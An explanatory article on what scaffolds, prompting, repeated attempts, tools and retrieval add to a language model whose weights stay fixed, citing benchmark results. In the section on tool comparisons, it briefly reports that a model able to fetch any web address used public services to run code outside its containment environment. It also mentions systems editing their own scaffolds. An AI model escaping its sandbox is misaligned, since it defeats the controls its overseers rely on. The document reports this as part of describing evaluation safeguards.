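# How much a fixed AI model gains from scaffolding, tools and prompting

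## What can be changed around a model whose weights stay fixed

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that set how strongly each small unit in a network acts on the next. Developers set the weights by training, which means running the network on a huge number of examples and adjusting the weights whenever the output is wrong. After training, engineers can still get more out of the model without changing its weights. They can write clearer instructions, supply documents, connect the model to other programs, let it try the same problem several times, or write a better program to direct the work.

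Researchers call a model whose weights don't change fixed or frozen. They call everything around it the scaffold, though many engineers now write "harness". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats any AI agent as a model paired with a scaffold, and an agent can be improved by updating either one. Updating the scaffold is usually faster and easier to undo, while updating the weights has more stable effects that spread across many tasks.

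### What training and inference cost, and who pays

Pre-training gives a model its broad base of information and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with narrower data and with rewards for good output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

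The cost of training a model can differ by a factor of four to ten, depending on whether it covers only the final training run or all computing for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final runs behind released models. Much of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The final runs took 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. Any comparison between the price of a scaffold and the price of training therefore depends on which costs are counted.

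Running the finished model is called inference. The developer pays for training before the model has any customers, whereas inference costs money every time someone uses the model. Customers cover that cost through subscriptions or a price per unit of text, and people who run a downloadable model themselves pay for the chips directly. Working from press reports, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Spending has risen steeply since then, and according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

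Building a scaffold around an existing model avoids the cost of training and requires spending only on inference and labour, which is why the size of the gains matters. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If scaffolds add much on top, a forecast based on that trend alone will underestimate progress. Developers also test models for dangerous abilities before release, and a test with a poor scaffold can clear a model that a better scaffold would later make hazardous. For this reason, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) suggested a "safety buffer", with protective measures starting below the level of ability that evaluators consider hazardous. The paper also noted that few organisations can afford to train a frontier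 model, but many more can afford to enhance one. If a system had no access to large training runs because of cost, law or a shortage of chips, most of its remaining room for improvement would lie in the scaffold, which people could rewrite or the system might edit itself.

### How a fixed model produces an answer

A model's input, called its context, consists of the instructions, the user's question, any documents, and whatever the exchange has produced so far. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the context and its weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A small program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. This repeats until a stop marker or a length limit ends it. Models that "reason" work the same way, but they first produce a long stretch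 of intermediate working, which becomes part of the context the answer depends on.

The weights do not change at any point in this process. A fixed model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless somebody puts it back into the context. An engineer who cannot touch the weights has two places to work, namely what goes into the context and what happens to the text that comes out. In practice that leaves five things to change:

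- the prompt, meaning the instructions and any solved examples that go with them;
- the documents that accompany it, which a person can paste in or a search program can fetch (retrieval);
- the tools, which are programs such as a shell, a browser or a calculator that the model calls by writing a command, and whose output returns to the context;
- the number of attempts at a task, with some way of choosing among them;
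- the control program, which assembles the context, runs the commands and decides when to stop.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold differently, by function, into observation, context, control, action, state and verification. It treats record-keeping (state) and checking (verification) as separate categories, although in many agents the control program does both.

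### One bug, from a bare question to an agent

Suppose a web shop's order history leaves out its last page. A customer with ten orders, shown four to a page, should get three pages but gets two, because a function divides the number of orders by the page size and rounds down.

If the shop's programmer types only "my last page of orders is missing, how do I fix it?", a good model will probably suggest rounding as the cause, since its training text contained many bugs of this kind. But it cannot write a patch for code that is absent from its context. A better prompt can narrow the problem by naming the programming language, giving the case of the ten orders, and asking the model to work through the arithmetic before proposing a change, but the file is still missing. As Guo and colleagues put it, prompting addresses a problem of expression and cannot supply missing knowledge.

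Pasting in the function fixes that, and the model now returns a one-line patch that rounds up. But suppose the invoice page, in another file, uses the same function and adds one to the result, because an earlier programmer noticed the shortfall and worked around it. With the patch in place, the customer's invoices run to four pages, one too many. The programmer didn't know about the workaround, and the prompt didn't mention it.

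If the model has a shell as a tool, it can write commands to search the code for every use of the function and to run the shop's tests. The search finds the invoice file, and the tests show that an invoice check that used to pass now fails. Both results go into the context, so the model can correct the two files together in its next patch.

The programmer can also give the model more attempts by asking for ten separate patches, running the tests on each, and keeping one that passes them all. This helps if the model sometimes gets the repair right and the tests can distinguish a correct patch from an incorrect one.

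In a chat window, the programmer does the fetching and running by copying and pasting. A control program can do this instead. It sends the context to the model, extracts a command from the reply, runs it, appends the output, and calls the model again. It can also trim old output when the context fills up, restore files after a bad edit, and stop when the tests pass or the budget runs out. A model in such a loop is an agent. The loop adds a way to correct mistakes. Guo and colleagues describe supplying good context alone as "feedforward", with no mechanism for detecting a mistake once it has happened. Correction still depends on the loop's checks, so if the shop has no test for invoices, the agent may well stop with the invoices broken.

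### Where fine-tuning begins

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been through pre-training, typically on far less data. It changes the weights, so its gains do not count as gains of a fixed model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported gains from both fine-tuning and repeated attempts by a fixed model on the same benchmark, HumanEval, which consists of 164 hand-written Python exercises with tests. GPT-3 solved none of them. Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI fine-tuned on 159 gigabytes of Python code, solved 28.8 percent with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts per problem and no further training, the same Codex produced at least one correct solution for 70.2 percent of them.

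A technique's name often doesn't show whether it changes the model's weights. "Retrieval" can mean placing documents in the context, which leaves the weights alone, or training the model further so that it draws on a database of text. "Tool use" is ambiguous in the same way. This ambiguity affects how to read the figures in the review by Davidson and colleagues, the usual source for the claim that inexpensive enhancements can improve a model as much as a large increase in training. They found that most of the enhancements they surveyed improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would (a measure they call the compute-equivalent gain), and that the fine-tuning typically cost under 1 percent of the original training. But of the sixteen entries in their summary, only four have a one-time training cost of zero. Eleven include some training, and one has no cost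 figure. The two largest gains both come from entries that include training.

The costs that Davidson and colleagues estimated for ten of the entries show the difference:

| Technique | What it involves | One-time training (share of original training compute) | Compute per answer (multiple of the plain model's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | 0 | 5 to 50 |
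| Chain of thought | Prompting for step-by-step working | 0 | 10 |
| Tree of thoughts | Search over partial solutions | 0 | 100 |
| LATS agent | Tree search guided by feedback, such as test results | 0 | about 80 |
| WebGPT | Training on records of people using a web browser | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Verification | A trained grader picks among 100 solutions | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Toolformer | Training to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools | about 0.1% | 1 |
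| InstructGPT | Training on human instructions and preferences | about 0.31% | 1 |
| Memory retrieval | Training to use text from a database | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| Data cleaning | Further training on carefully cleaned science text | about 10% | 1 |

Methods that leave the weights fixed use extra compute on every answer, while most methods that include training use it once, after which the model needs about as much compute per answer as before. Verification uses extra compute both in training and on every answer. A hundredfold increase in inference compute may matter little for a single hard bug but be infeasible for a service with millions of users.

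Developers now train planning, tool use and recovery from errors into the weights of recent models before release, a trend that Guo and colleagues call internalization. When a scaffold greatly improves such a model's results, part of the gain comes from the developer's earlier training. "Fixed" means only that the weights stay the same once work on the scaffold starts.

### Counting successes: pass@1 and pass@k

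A model chooses each token partly at random, so it can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt solves a task, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. Chen and colleagues printed three HumanEval problems on which a single attempt by Codex succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On the third problem, 100 attempts would produce at least one solution about 39 percent of the time.

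The obvious way to measure pass@10 is to make ten attempts at each task and see whether any succeeds, but the result swings a good deal from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead made a larger number of attempts n at each problem (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a. The denominator counts every possible group of k attempts out of the n. The numerator counts the groups that consist entirely of failures. Their ratio is the chance that a randomly chosen group contains no success, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

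The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which 50 of 200 attempts pass. Pass@1 is 50/200, or 0.25. The chance that ten different attempts all fail is 150/200 × 149/199 × … × 141/191, or 0.052, so pass@10 is 0.948. Estimating pass@10 from the measured pass@1, as 1 − (1 − 0.25)^10, gives 0.944. That is close in this example, but the shortcut underestimates pass@10 on average.

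*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for the formula. The attempts must be independent draws from the model on the same prompt, and n must be reasonably large compared with k. If an agent reads the error message from its failed patch and tries again, its attempts are not independent. The success rate after ten rounds of repair is therefore not pass@10, even if both involve ten patches.

Pass@k also assumes that something can pick out the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score when an oracle that knows the tests chooses the best of k samples. Codex-S, a version of Codex with additional fine-tuning, solved 37.7 percent of the problems with one attempt and 77.5 percent when the tests selected from 100 attempts. When the attempt was instead chosen by the model's highest average log-probability per token, which requires no tests, it solved 44.5 percent, a gain of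 about 7 points rather than about 40.

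## Better prompts: instructions, examples and step-by-step reasoning

The prompt is the easiest part of a scaffold to change, since a better one needs no new software. A model continues the text in its context, and usually many continuations would be reasonable. A question about the capital of Australia could lead to one word, a full sentence or a page on the history of Canberra. Instructions narrow the choice by stating the task and the form of the answer. Solved examples narrow it further. A few-shot prompt includes several of them before the real question, while a zero-shot prompt has none. A prompt can also make the model write out intermediate steps before its answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting.

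### One problem with and without written steps

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this problem as an illustration: a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, so how many does it have now? Their prompt first showed a solved problem about tennis balls. In one version the example gave only its result, and the model also replied with a bare answer, 27, which is wrong. In the other version the example included its working, and the model wrote out its own:

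23 − 20 = 3

3 + 6 = 9

To answer directly, the model has to do both the subtraction and the addition before it produces its first digit. When it writes out the steps, the 3 is already in its context when it reaches the addition, so only a small sum remains. The longer reply also uses more computation.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra computation alone could explain the gain. They had two models write a row of dots, as long as the equation for the problem, before answering. The models did about as well as they did with no steps. The same was true when the prompt made them give the answer first and the steps afterwards. So the steps have to contain something useful and come before the answer.

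### The first experiments, 2020 to 2022

Few-shot prompting became a standard technique with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave it 10 to 100 examples, as many as its context could hold. They tested it on two sets of factual questions, WebQuestions and TriviaQA. On WebQuestions, accuracy rose from 14.4 percent with no examples to 25.3 percent with one and 41.5 percent with the full number. On TriviaQA, it rose only from 64.3 percent with no examples to 71.2 percent with the full number. Brown and colleagues suggest that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text, which would have given it more to learn from the examples.

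In some cases the examples mainly conveyed a format. The LAMBADA benchmark asks for the last word of a passage, but without examples the prompt didn't indicate that exactly one word was missing, and GPT-3 gave some probability to longer continuations. Fill-in-the-blank examples raised its accuracy from 76.2 to 86.4 percent, but lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points. Other gains are harder to attribute to format. When Brown and colleagues inserted a random symbol or space between the letters of a word and asked for the original, GPT-3 succeeded 8 percent of the time without examples and 67 percent with them. They thought it unlikely that the training text contained this exercise.

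Examples with bare answers did much less for arithmetic in several steps. Wei and colleagues added written working to eight examples and tested models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

| Model | Weights | Solved, examples with answers only | Solved, examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 family | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 family | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
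| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM (Google) | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and their scores fell. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for a gain at around 100 billion weights, although PaLM gained 20 points at 62 billion. The gain also depended on the problem. On single-step problems, the largest PaLM scored 94.1 percent with or without written steps, and the largest GPT-3 model fell from 90.9 to 88.8 percent with them.

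Most of the gain from step-by-step reasoning turned out not to require worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) placed the sentence "Let's think step by step" where the answer would begin. Once the model had written its steps, a second prompt repeated them and asked for the final answer. This raised the score of a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K, and from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. With eight examples in the prompt, the same model scored 15.6 percent on GSM8K when the examples gave only answers and 48.7 percent when they included the steps.

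The technique helped much less outside mathematics. Kojima and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 68.8 to 64.6 percent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) later reviewed more than 100 papers, ran 14 models on 20 datasets, and found strong gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, they found almost identical accuracy with and without step-by-step reasoning, unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign.

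### Right answers that the grader could not read

Benchmark scores usually come from a short program that looks for the answer in a set place. If a correct answer appears somewhere else, the program marks it wrong. A prompt can therefore raise a score by changing only the format of the reply.

Kojima and colleagues tested two phrases for drawing out the final answer, so their results can roughly separate the effect of reasoning steps from that of repairing the answer format. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing should get about half of them right. With the first phrase and no steps, the model scored 12.7 percent, and the step-by-step prompt appeared to add 42 points. But with the plainer phrase "The answer is", the model scored 54.3 percent without steps and 52.3 percent with them, so the whole gain under the first phrase came from format repair. On a puzzle about coin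 flips, changing the phrase added 41 points and the steps added another 34. On GSM8K, the phrase made a difference of only 2 points, so the gain came from the steps.

Few-shot gains can have the same cause. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined common grading programs that take the last number in a reply to a GSM8K problem as the answer. The paper's prompt, like many others, instructed the model to box its answer. If a reply boxes the 9 and then mentions the cafeteria's original 23 apples, such a program grades 23 as the answer. Under this grader, worked examples seemed to help recent open models. When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to grade the boxed answer, the advantage disappeared, and prompts with no examples did best.

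Cheng and colleagues then tried several methods of choosing eight examples, all with the corrected grader. For strong models such as Qwen2.5-72B, the examples usually left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" also made little difference for that model. Older or weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still gained substantially from the examples. Cheng and colleagues think that newer models were trained on so much step-by-step working that they no longer need examples of it in the prompt, though they tested this only on mathematics.

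Better models still have this problem. In a 2026 test on GSM8K, a Qwen model with 125 billion weights left out the required box in 81 percent of its direct answers, and a strict grader would have failed all of those. Format repair doesn't improve a model's reasoning, but it's still useful in a working scaffold because a control program can't run a command it can't find in the reply.

### When models write the steps unprompted

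In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason before each answer. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) compared it with Medprompt, the best prompting method that the same group at Microsoft had built for GPT-4. Medprompt finds solved exam questions similar to the new one, shows them to the model with step-by-step explanations, runs the model several times with the answer options shuffled, and takes a majority vote. With Medprompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.2 percent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When given only the question, o1-preview scored 96.0 percent, at a lower cost.

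Most of Medprompt's parts did little for o1-preview. Five examples lowered its MedQA score, and across several medical benchmarks examples made no difference or hurt on average. A more detailed description of the task helped slightly, while voting helped on every benchmark. When the prompt told the model to spend longer reasoning, it did so and its accuracy rose. The cost of running all 1,273 MedQA questions rose from about $5 at 88 percent accuracy (with GPT-4o, a cheaper model, and a few examples) to about $50 at 92 percent (GPT-4o with Medprompt) and about $500 at 96 percent (five votes from o1-preview).

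The most recent measurements show why estimates of the chain-of-thought gain disagree. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compared step-by-step prompting with two kinds of direct answer in 36 models. For a "requested" answer, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working. For a "forced" answer, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, leaving no room for working.

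The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, run with its built-in reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it scored 2.7 points higher with the step-by-step prompt than when asked for a bare answer, and 16.0 points higher than when forced to give one. The gains differ because the model mostly ignored the request for a bare answer: 79 percent of its replies to that request ran past 16 tokens, and every long one that the researchers sampled contained a reasoning step. Written steps therefore still help a current model a good deal, but asking for them adds little because the model writes them anyway. The 2.7-point gain is the relevant figure for somebody building a scaffold, since nobody cuts replies short in normal use. The flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

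The choice of comparison also affects the old finding that larger models gain more from step-by-step prompts. Ariel and colleagues looked at eight series of models, each from one developer in several sizes. On MATH-500, larger models gained more in seven of the series when the comparison was with requested answers, but in only four when it was with forced answers. On a set of logic and language tasks, they gained more in six series when compared with requested answers and in all eight when compared with forced answers.

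Few-shot prompting helped or hurt depending on the baseline. On GSM8K, five examples that gave only the answers lowered average accuracy by 5.7 points compared with requested answers, but raised it by 2.9 points compared with forced ones. The examples taught the models to be brief, which cut the share of long replies from 44 to 4 percent, and the models lost the benefit of the working they would otherwise have written.

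Longer replies also take more time. On one MATH-500 question in the study, a mid-sized Qwen model used 12 tokens for its forced answer, which was wrong, 84 for its requested answer and 218 for its step-by-step answer, which was correct. The step-by-step answer takes roughly eighteen times as long to generate as the forced one. The extra time may be justified on a hard problem, but it is hard to justify on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages and the median gain from step-by-step prompting was 0.7 points.

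### Sensitivity to wording

Small changes in a prompt can have large effects. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 opening phrases on MultiArith, where the model scored 17.7 percent without one. "Let's think step by step" raised the score to 78.7 percent, "Let's think" to 57.5 and "The answer is after the proof" to 45.7. "Don't think. Just feel" gave 18.8 percent and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5. The wording of worked examples also matters. When two members of Wei's team each wrote the steps for the same coin-flip examples, one set led to 99.6 percent accuracy and the other to 71.4. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, that small changes in the prompt or the scoring could give dramatically different results for the same model.

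At least in mathematics, much of this sensitivity seems to come from whether the wording leads the model to write out its working. Ariel and colleagues reworded the sentence that asked for the final answer. In every model whose share of long replies changed noticeably, accuracy was higher under the wordings that produced more long replies. When models had to answer without any working, their average accuracy varied only between 22.8 and 25.1 percent across six different requests.

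Because wording matters this much, prompt optimizers such as GEPA search for better prompts by having a model rewrite the prompt and testing the result, with uneven success. According to *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), Darshan and Divekar found that optimizing prompts for AI judges failed to improve on the original in 6 of 10 configurations. One explanation, from *p1* (2026), is that an optimizer needs candidate prompts whose scores differ. On a varied set of tasks, such as mathematics problems of many kinds, a prompt that helps with some questions hurts on others, so the average scores are nearly equal.

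Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked at the individual edits. Their main analysis covers 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from one optimizer, with the change in accuracy that followed each revision. For each kind of edit, they compared revisions that included it with revisions that did not. They weighted the two groups to make them similar in what was known beforehand, such as the length of the old prompt and how much room it left for improvement. Four associations survived a correction for the number of tests:

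- On mathematics, revisions that added general directives such as "make sure to" or "remember to" did 10.3 points worse than those that did not.
- On logic puzzles, adding a demand for brevity or simplicity went with a result 8.3 points worse.
- On tasks that require following a sequence of operations, redundant or irrelevant text went with a result 6.0 points worse.
- On the same sequential tasks, prompts to reason or to monitor one's own work went with a result 6.2 points better.

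The brevity result fits what Ariel and colleagues found, and Gong and Wen also suggest that instructions to be brief may suppress reasoning steps. The mathematics result is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it comes mostly from one benchmark, MultiArith, and the models already averaged 97 percent on mathematics before any edit, so scores had much more room to fall than to rise. Gong and Wen checked for such a ceiling across all the tasks and judged its effect minor. Optimizers also tend to make several edits at once, and they may add directives when a prompt is already doing badly. The associations are therefore more useful as a list of edits to test one at a time than as rules for writing prompts.

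## Tools and retrieval: giving the model outside information and exact computation

A better prompt can only bring out what the weights already contain. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, learned from text that ends in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, so rewording a question won't make it a reliable source for an exchange rate from August. A tool can look up the rate and put it in the context, and retrieval can do the same with documents. Tools also compute exactly. A model writes the digits of a long multiplication one token at a time and can get any of them wrong, whereas a calculator follows a fixed procedure. Writing out the steps helps with short sums but is a poor way to add up ten thousand invoices.

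### A tool call, step by step

Suppose a customer of the web shop asks what a $349 lamp costs in euros today, and the shop has connected its model to a currency converter. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The control program puts a description of the tool in the context, with its name, a sentence on what it does, and the inputs it needs (an amount and two currency codes).
2. The model replies with a request in a fixed format, which names the tool and fills in 349, USD and EUR.
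3. The control program recognises the request and runs the converter, which is ordinary software outside the model.
4. The program adds the output, say 300.14, to the context and runs the model again. The model now writes its answer to the customer.

The software that gives a model tools can be very short. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) started from a scaffold of 49 lines of Python, with a brief prompt, one tool for shell commands, and a loop that ends at the first reply without a tool call.

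Every step can fail. If the description is vague, the model may not use the tool when it should. If the request breaks the format, the program can't run it. A request can also be valid but wrong. If the model swaps the two currencies, the converter returns 405.81 without an error, and that is a plausible price for a lamp. The converter may be offline, or the model may misread a correct result. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions that needed a tool. Llama 3.3 70B called the tool every time, but only 35 percent of its final answers were correct.

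### Retrieval, step by step

Engineers call the usual arrangement retrieval-augmented generation. A program first splits the documents into passages, because whole documents would fill the context too quickly. It then indexes the passages by keyword or by embedding. A keyword index records which words occur in each passage. BM25, the standard formula for ranking with such an index, favours passages that contain the query's words and gives rare words more weight. An embedding index uses a separate neural network to turn each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the program ranks the passages and puts the best few (the "top k") in the context before the model writes its answer.

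A customer might ask "Can I send back a lamp I've opened?" when the relevant rule reads "Unsealed electrical goods may be returned within 14 days." The two share almost no words, so a keyword search could easily miss the rule, while an embedding search would probably find it. For a question about part number LX-4072, a keyword search works better because it finds the exact number, while an embedding search may return passages about similar lamps.

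Splitting documents into passages can separate a rule from its exceptions, so that the model sees only the rule. An old version of the returns policy may rank above the current one. The query may be wrong, particularly when the model has to write it, and no query can find a document that isn't in the collection. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, point out that later reasoning cannot recover evidence that the ranking step has dropped. In an agent, however, search is a tool, so the model can look at poor results and try another query.

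### The same model with and without tools

Anthropic tested several of its 2026 models with and without tools on three benchmarks. *Humanity's Last Exam* consists of 2,500 questions from subject experts, and the tools were web search, page fetching and code execution. In Chartography, the model takes readings from specialised charts, such as wind roses and contour maps. In BenchCAD, the model sees pictures of an industrial part and writes a program that reproduces its shape, scored from 0 to 1 on how well the two volumes overlap. For these last two tests, the tools were a container for running code and a tool for cropping images.

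| Test | Claude Opus 5, without → with tools | Claude Fable 5, without → with tools | Claude Fable 5.1, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 56.6% → 63.6% | 57.8% → 63.8% | 60.9% → 65.0% |
| Chartography | 29.6% → 83.0% | 36.6% → 84.2% | 42.6% → 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | 0.366 → 0.821 | 0.376 → 0.675 | 0.437 → 0.843 |

The gain on the exam was small partly because its authors wanted questions that a quick internet search could not answer. On the charts, the tools roughly doubled Fable 5.1's score without supplying new facts. The model already had the chart in its context, and the tools let it enlarge and measure parts of it. Anthropic also found that working on the images with code can be much cheaper than having the model reason for longer.

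Tools narrowed the gaps between the models on Chartography and the exam, but not on BenchCAD. On Chartography, the best and worst of the three models were 13 points apart without tools and about 3 points apart with them. On the exam, gains ranged from 7.0 points for Opus 5 to 4.1 for Fable 5.1, which had the highest score without tools. On BenchCAD, the gap between best and worst grew from 0.07 to 0.17 because Fable 5 gained much less than the other two. Stronger models may already be able to do some of what the tools provide. But three models from one developer are weak evidence for a trend, and the BenchCAD results don't fit it.

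Tools made little difference on ArXivMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems taken from the abstracts of recent papers. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards, scored 91.3 percent without tools and 93.9 percent with them. With four attempts at each of 49 problems, the difference is five correct attempts out of 196. The score without tools also left little room for improvement, and Anthropic could not rule out that some of the abstracts were in the training data.

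A search tool also complicates this kind of comparison, because the model may find the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model review every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if the model had retrieved it from such a source. It also restricted page fetching to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. In internal tests, a model that could fetch any address was able to use public web services to run its own code outside the environment meant to contain it.

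### Changing only the retriever

Comparing a model with and without tools shows what the whole set of tools adds, but not how much of the gain depends on the quality of the search. Live web search makes that hard to measure, because the web and the search engines keep changing. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for 830 difficult research questions. Each question has on average about 6 documents that contain the evidence and 76 that look relevant but aren't. The model could search any number of times, and each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. The researchers then replaced BM25 with an embedding retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and changed nothing else.

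| Model | Correct with keyword search | Correct with embedding search | Searches per question, keyword → embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 → 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 → 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 → 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 → 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 → 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 → 0.9 |

All six models did better with the embedding retriever than with BM25, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 more than doubled their scores. But a model that rewrites its queries well can make up for much of a search engine's weakness. GPT-5 with BM25 still beat GPT-4.1 with the embedding retriever by 20 points. When the researchers used the full question as a single query, BM25 placed only 1.2 percent of the evidence documents in its top five results. GPT-5 found 61.7 percent of those documents with the same BM25 index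 over about 23 searches of its own, while GPT-4.1 found 16.4 percent.

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents, so it didn't need to search. It then answered 93.5 percent of the questions correctly, and human annotators attributed its remaining errors to faulty reasoning. Most of its failures with search therefore came from not having the right text, but missed evidence doesn't explain the whole difference, because this test also left out the misleading documents.

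The search tool returned only the first 512 tokens of each document. For 13.5 percent of the questions, this cut the answer from every document that contained it. Adding a second tool that opened whole documents raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4 to 43.6 percent.

The advantage of embeddings may be smaller in a larger collection. When the researchers expanded theirs to almost 9.8 million documents, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4 to 7.1 percent with embedding search and rose from 3.5 to 5.4 percent with keyword search. They tested only two weak models this way, so the results are weak evidence of how GPT-5 would have done.

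Li and colleagues removed the retriever and gave the model ordinary terminal commands, such as grep, which lists every line that contains a given string. On BrowseComp-Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0 percent with the embedding retriever and 80.0 percent with the terminal, and the cost of the whole test fell from $1,440 to $1,016. BM25 also matches words and did badly, but the BM25 tool returned five shortened documents per search, whereas terminal commands let the model combine several clues in one search and read the lines around each match.

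Li and colleagues attribute the terminal's advantage to closer searching and checking within the evidence documents, and not mainly to finding more of them. The agent with the terminal often did better on questions where the agent with the retriever had already found some or all of these documents. How a tool returns text can therefore matter as much as which text it finds, and the same is true of the commands that coding agents use. Li and colleagues still consider keyword and embedding indexes effective for large collections that don't change.

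### Training a model to use tools

A model can be good at answering questions from evidence it is given but bad at searching for that evidence. Qwen3-32B answered 83 percent of the BrowseComp-Plus questions when given all the evidence, but only 10 percent when it had to search with the better retriever. It averaged less than one search per question, even though the prompt told it to use the tool.

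Developers first taught models to use tools by changing their weights, as with OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and Meta's Toolformer (2023). Google's REALM (2020) helped introduce retrieval-augmented pre-training, in which a model learns to draw on retrieved documents during pre-training. Developers now train models to use tools before release, so an engineer can add a search tool without changing the weights.

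A model's persistence in searching can still be partly adjusted after training. The open model gpt-oss-120B has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. With the embedding retriever, moving from low to high increased its searches from about 2 to 18 per question and its accuracy from 24.9 to 42.9 percent. The weights were the same, but each answer cost far more at the high setting.

### When tools and extra text make answers worse

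A tool can lower a model's accuracy even when the model never calls it. Paturi and colleagues wrote 500 easy questions in ten subjects and paired each subject with a related tool that could not answer the questions, such as a weather lookup for general questions about the atmosphere. The six models they tested answered 98.2 percent of the questions correctly without a tool and 63.5 percent with the unnecessary tool in the context.

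| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unnecessary tool available | Share of questions on which it called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Flash-Lite rarely called the tool, so useless calls can't explain most of its losses. Without a tool, it had correctly named the anemometer as an instrument, but with the weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues think that such models treat the tool's purpose as a limit on what they may answer. Answers suffered most when the tool was most closely related to the question, which fits this explanation. One of the worst results came from pairing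 indefinite integrals with a tool for definite ones.

A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite from 23.4 to 64.4 percent, though models then used the tool somewhat less on questions that did need it. None of the six models is newer than 2025, and two were almost unaffected, so an engineer should first test whether their own model has the problem.

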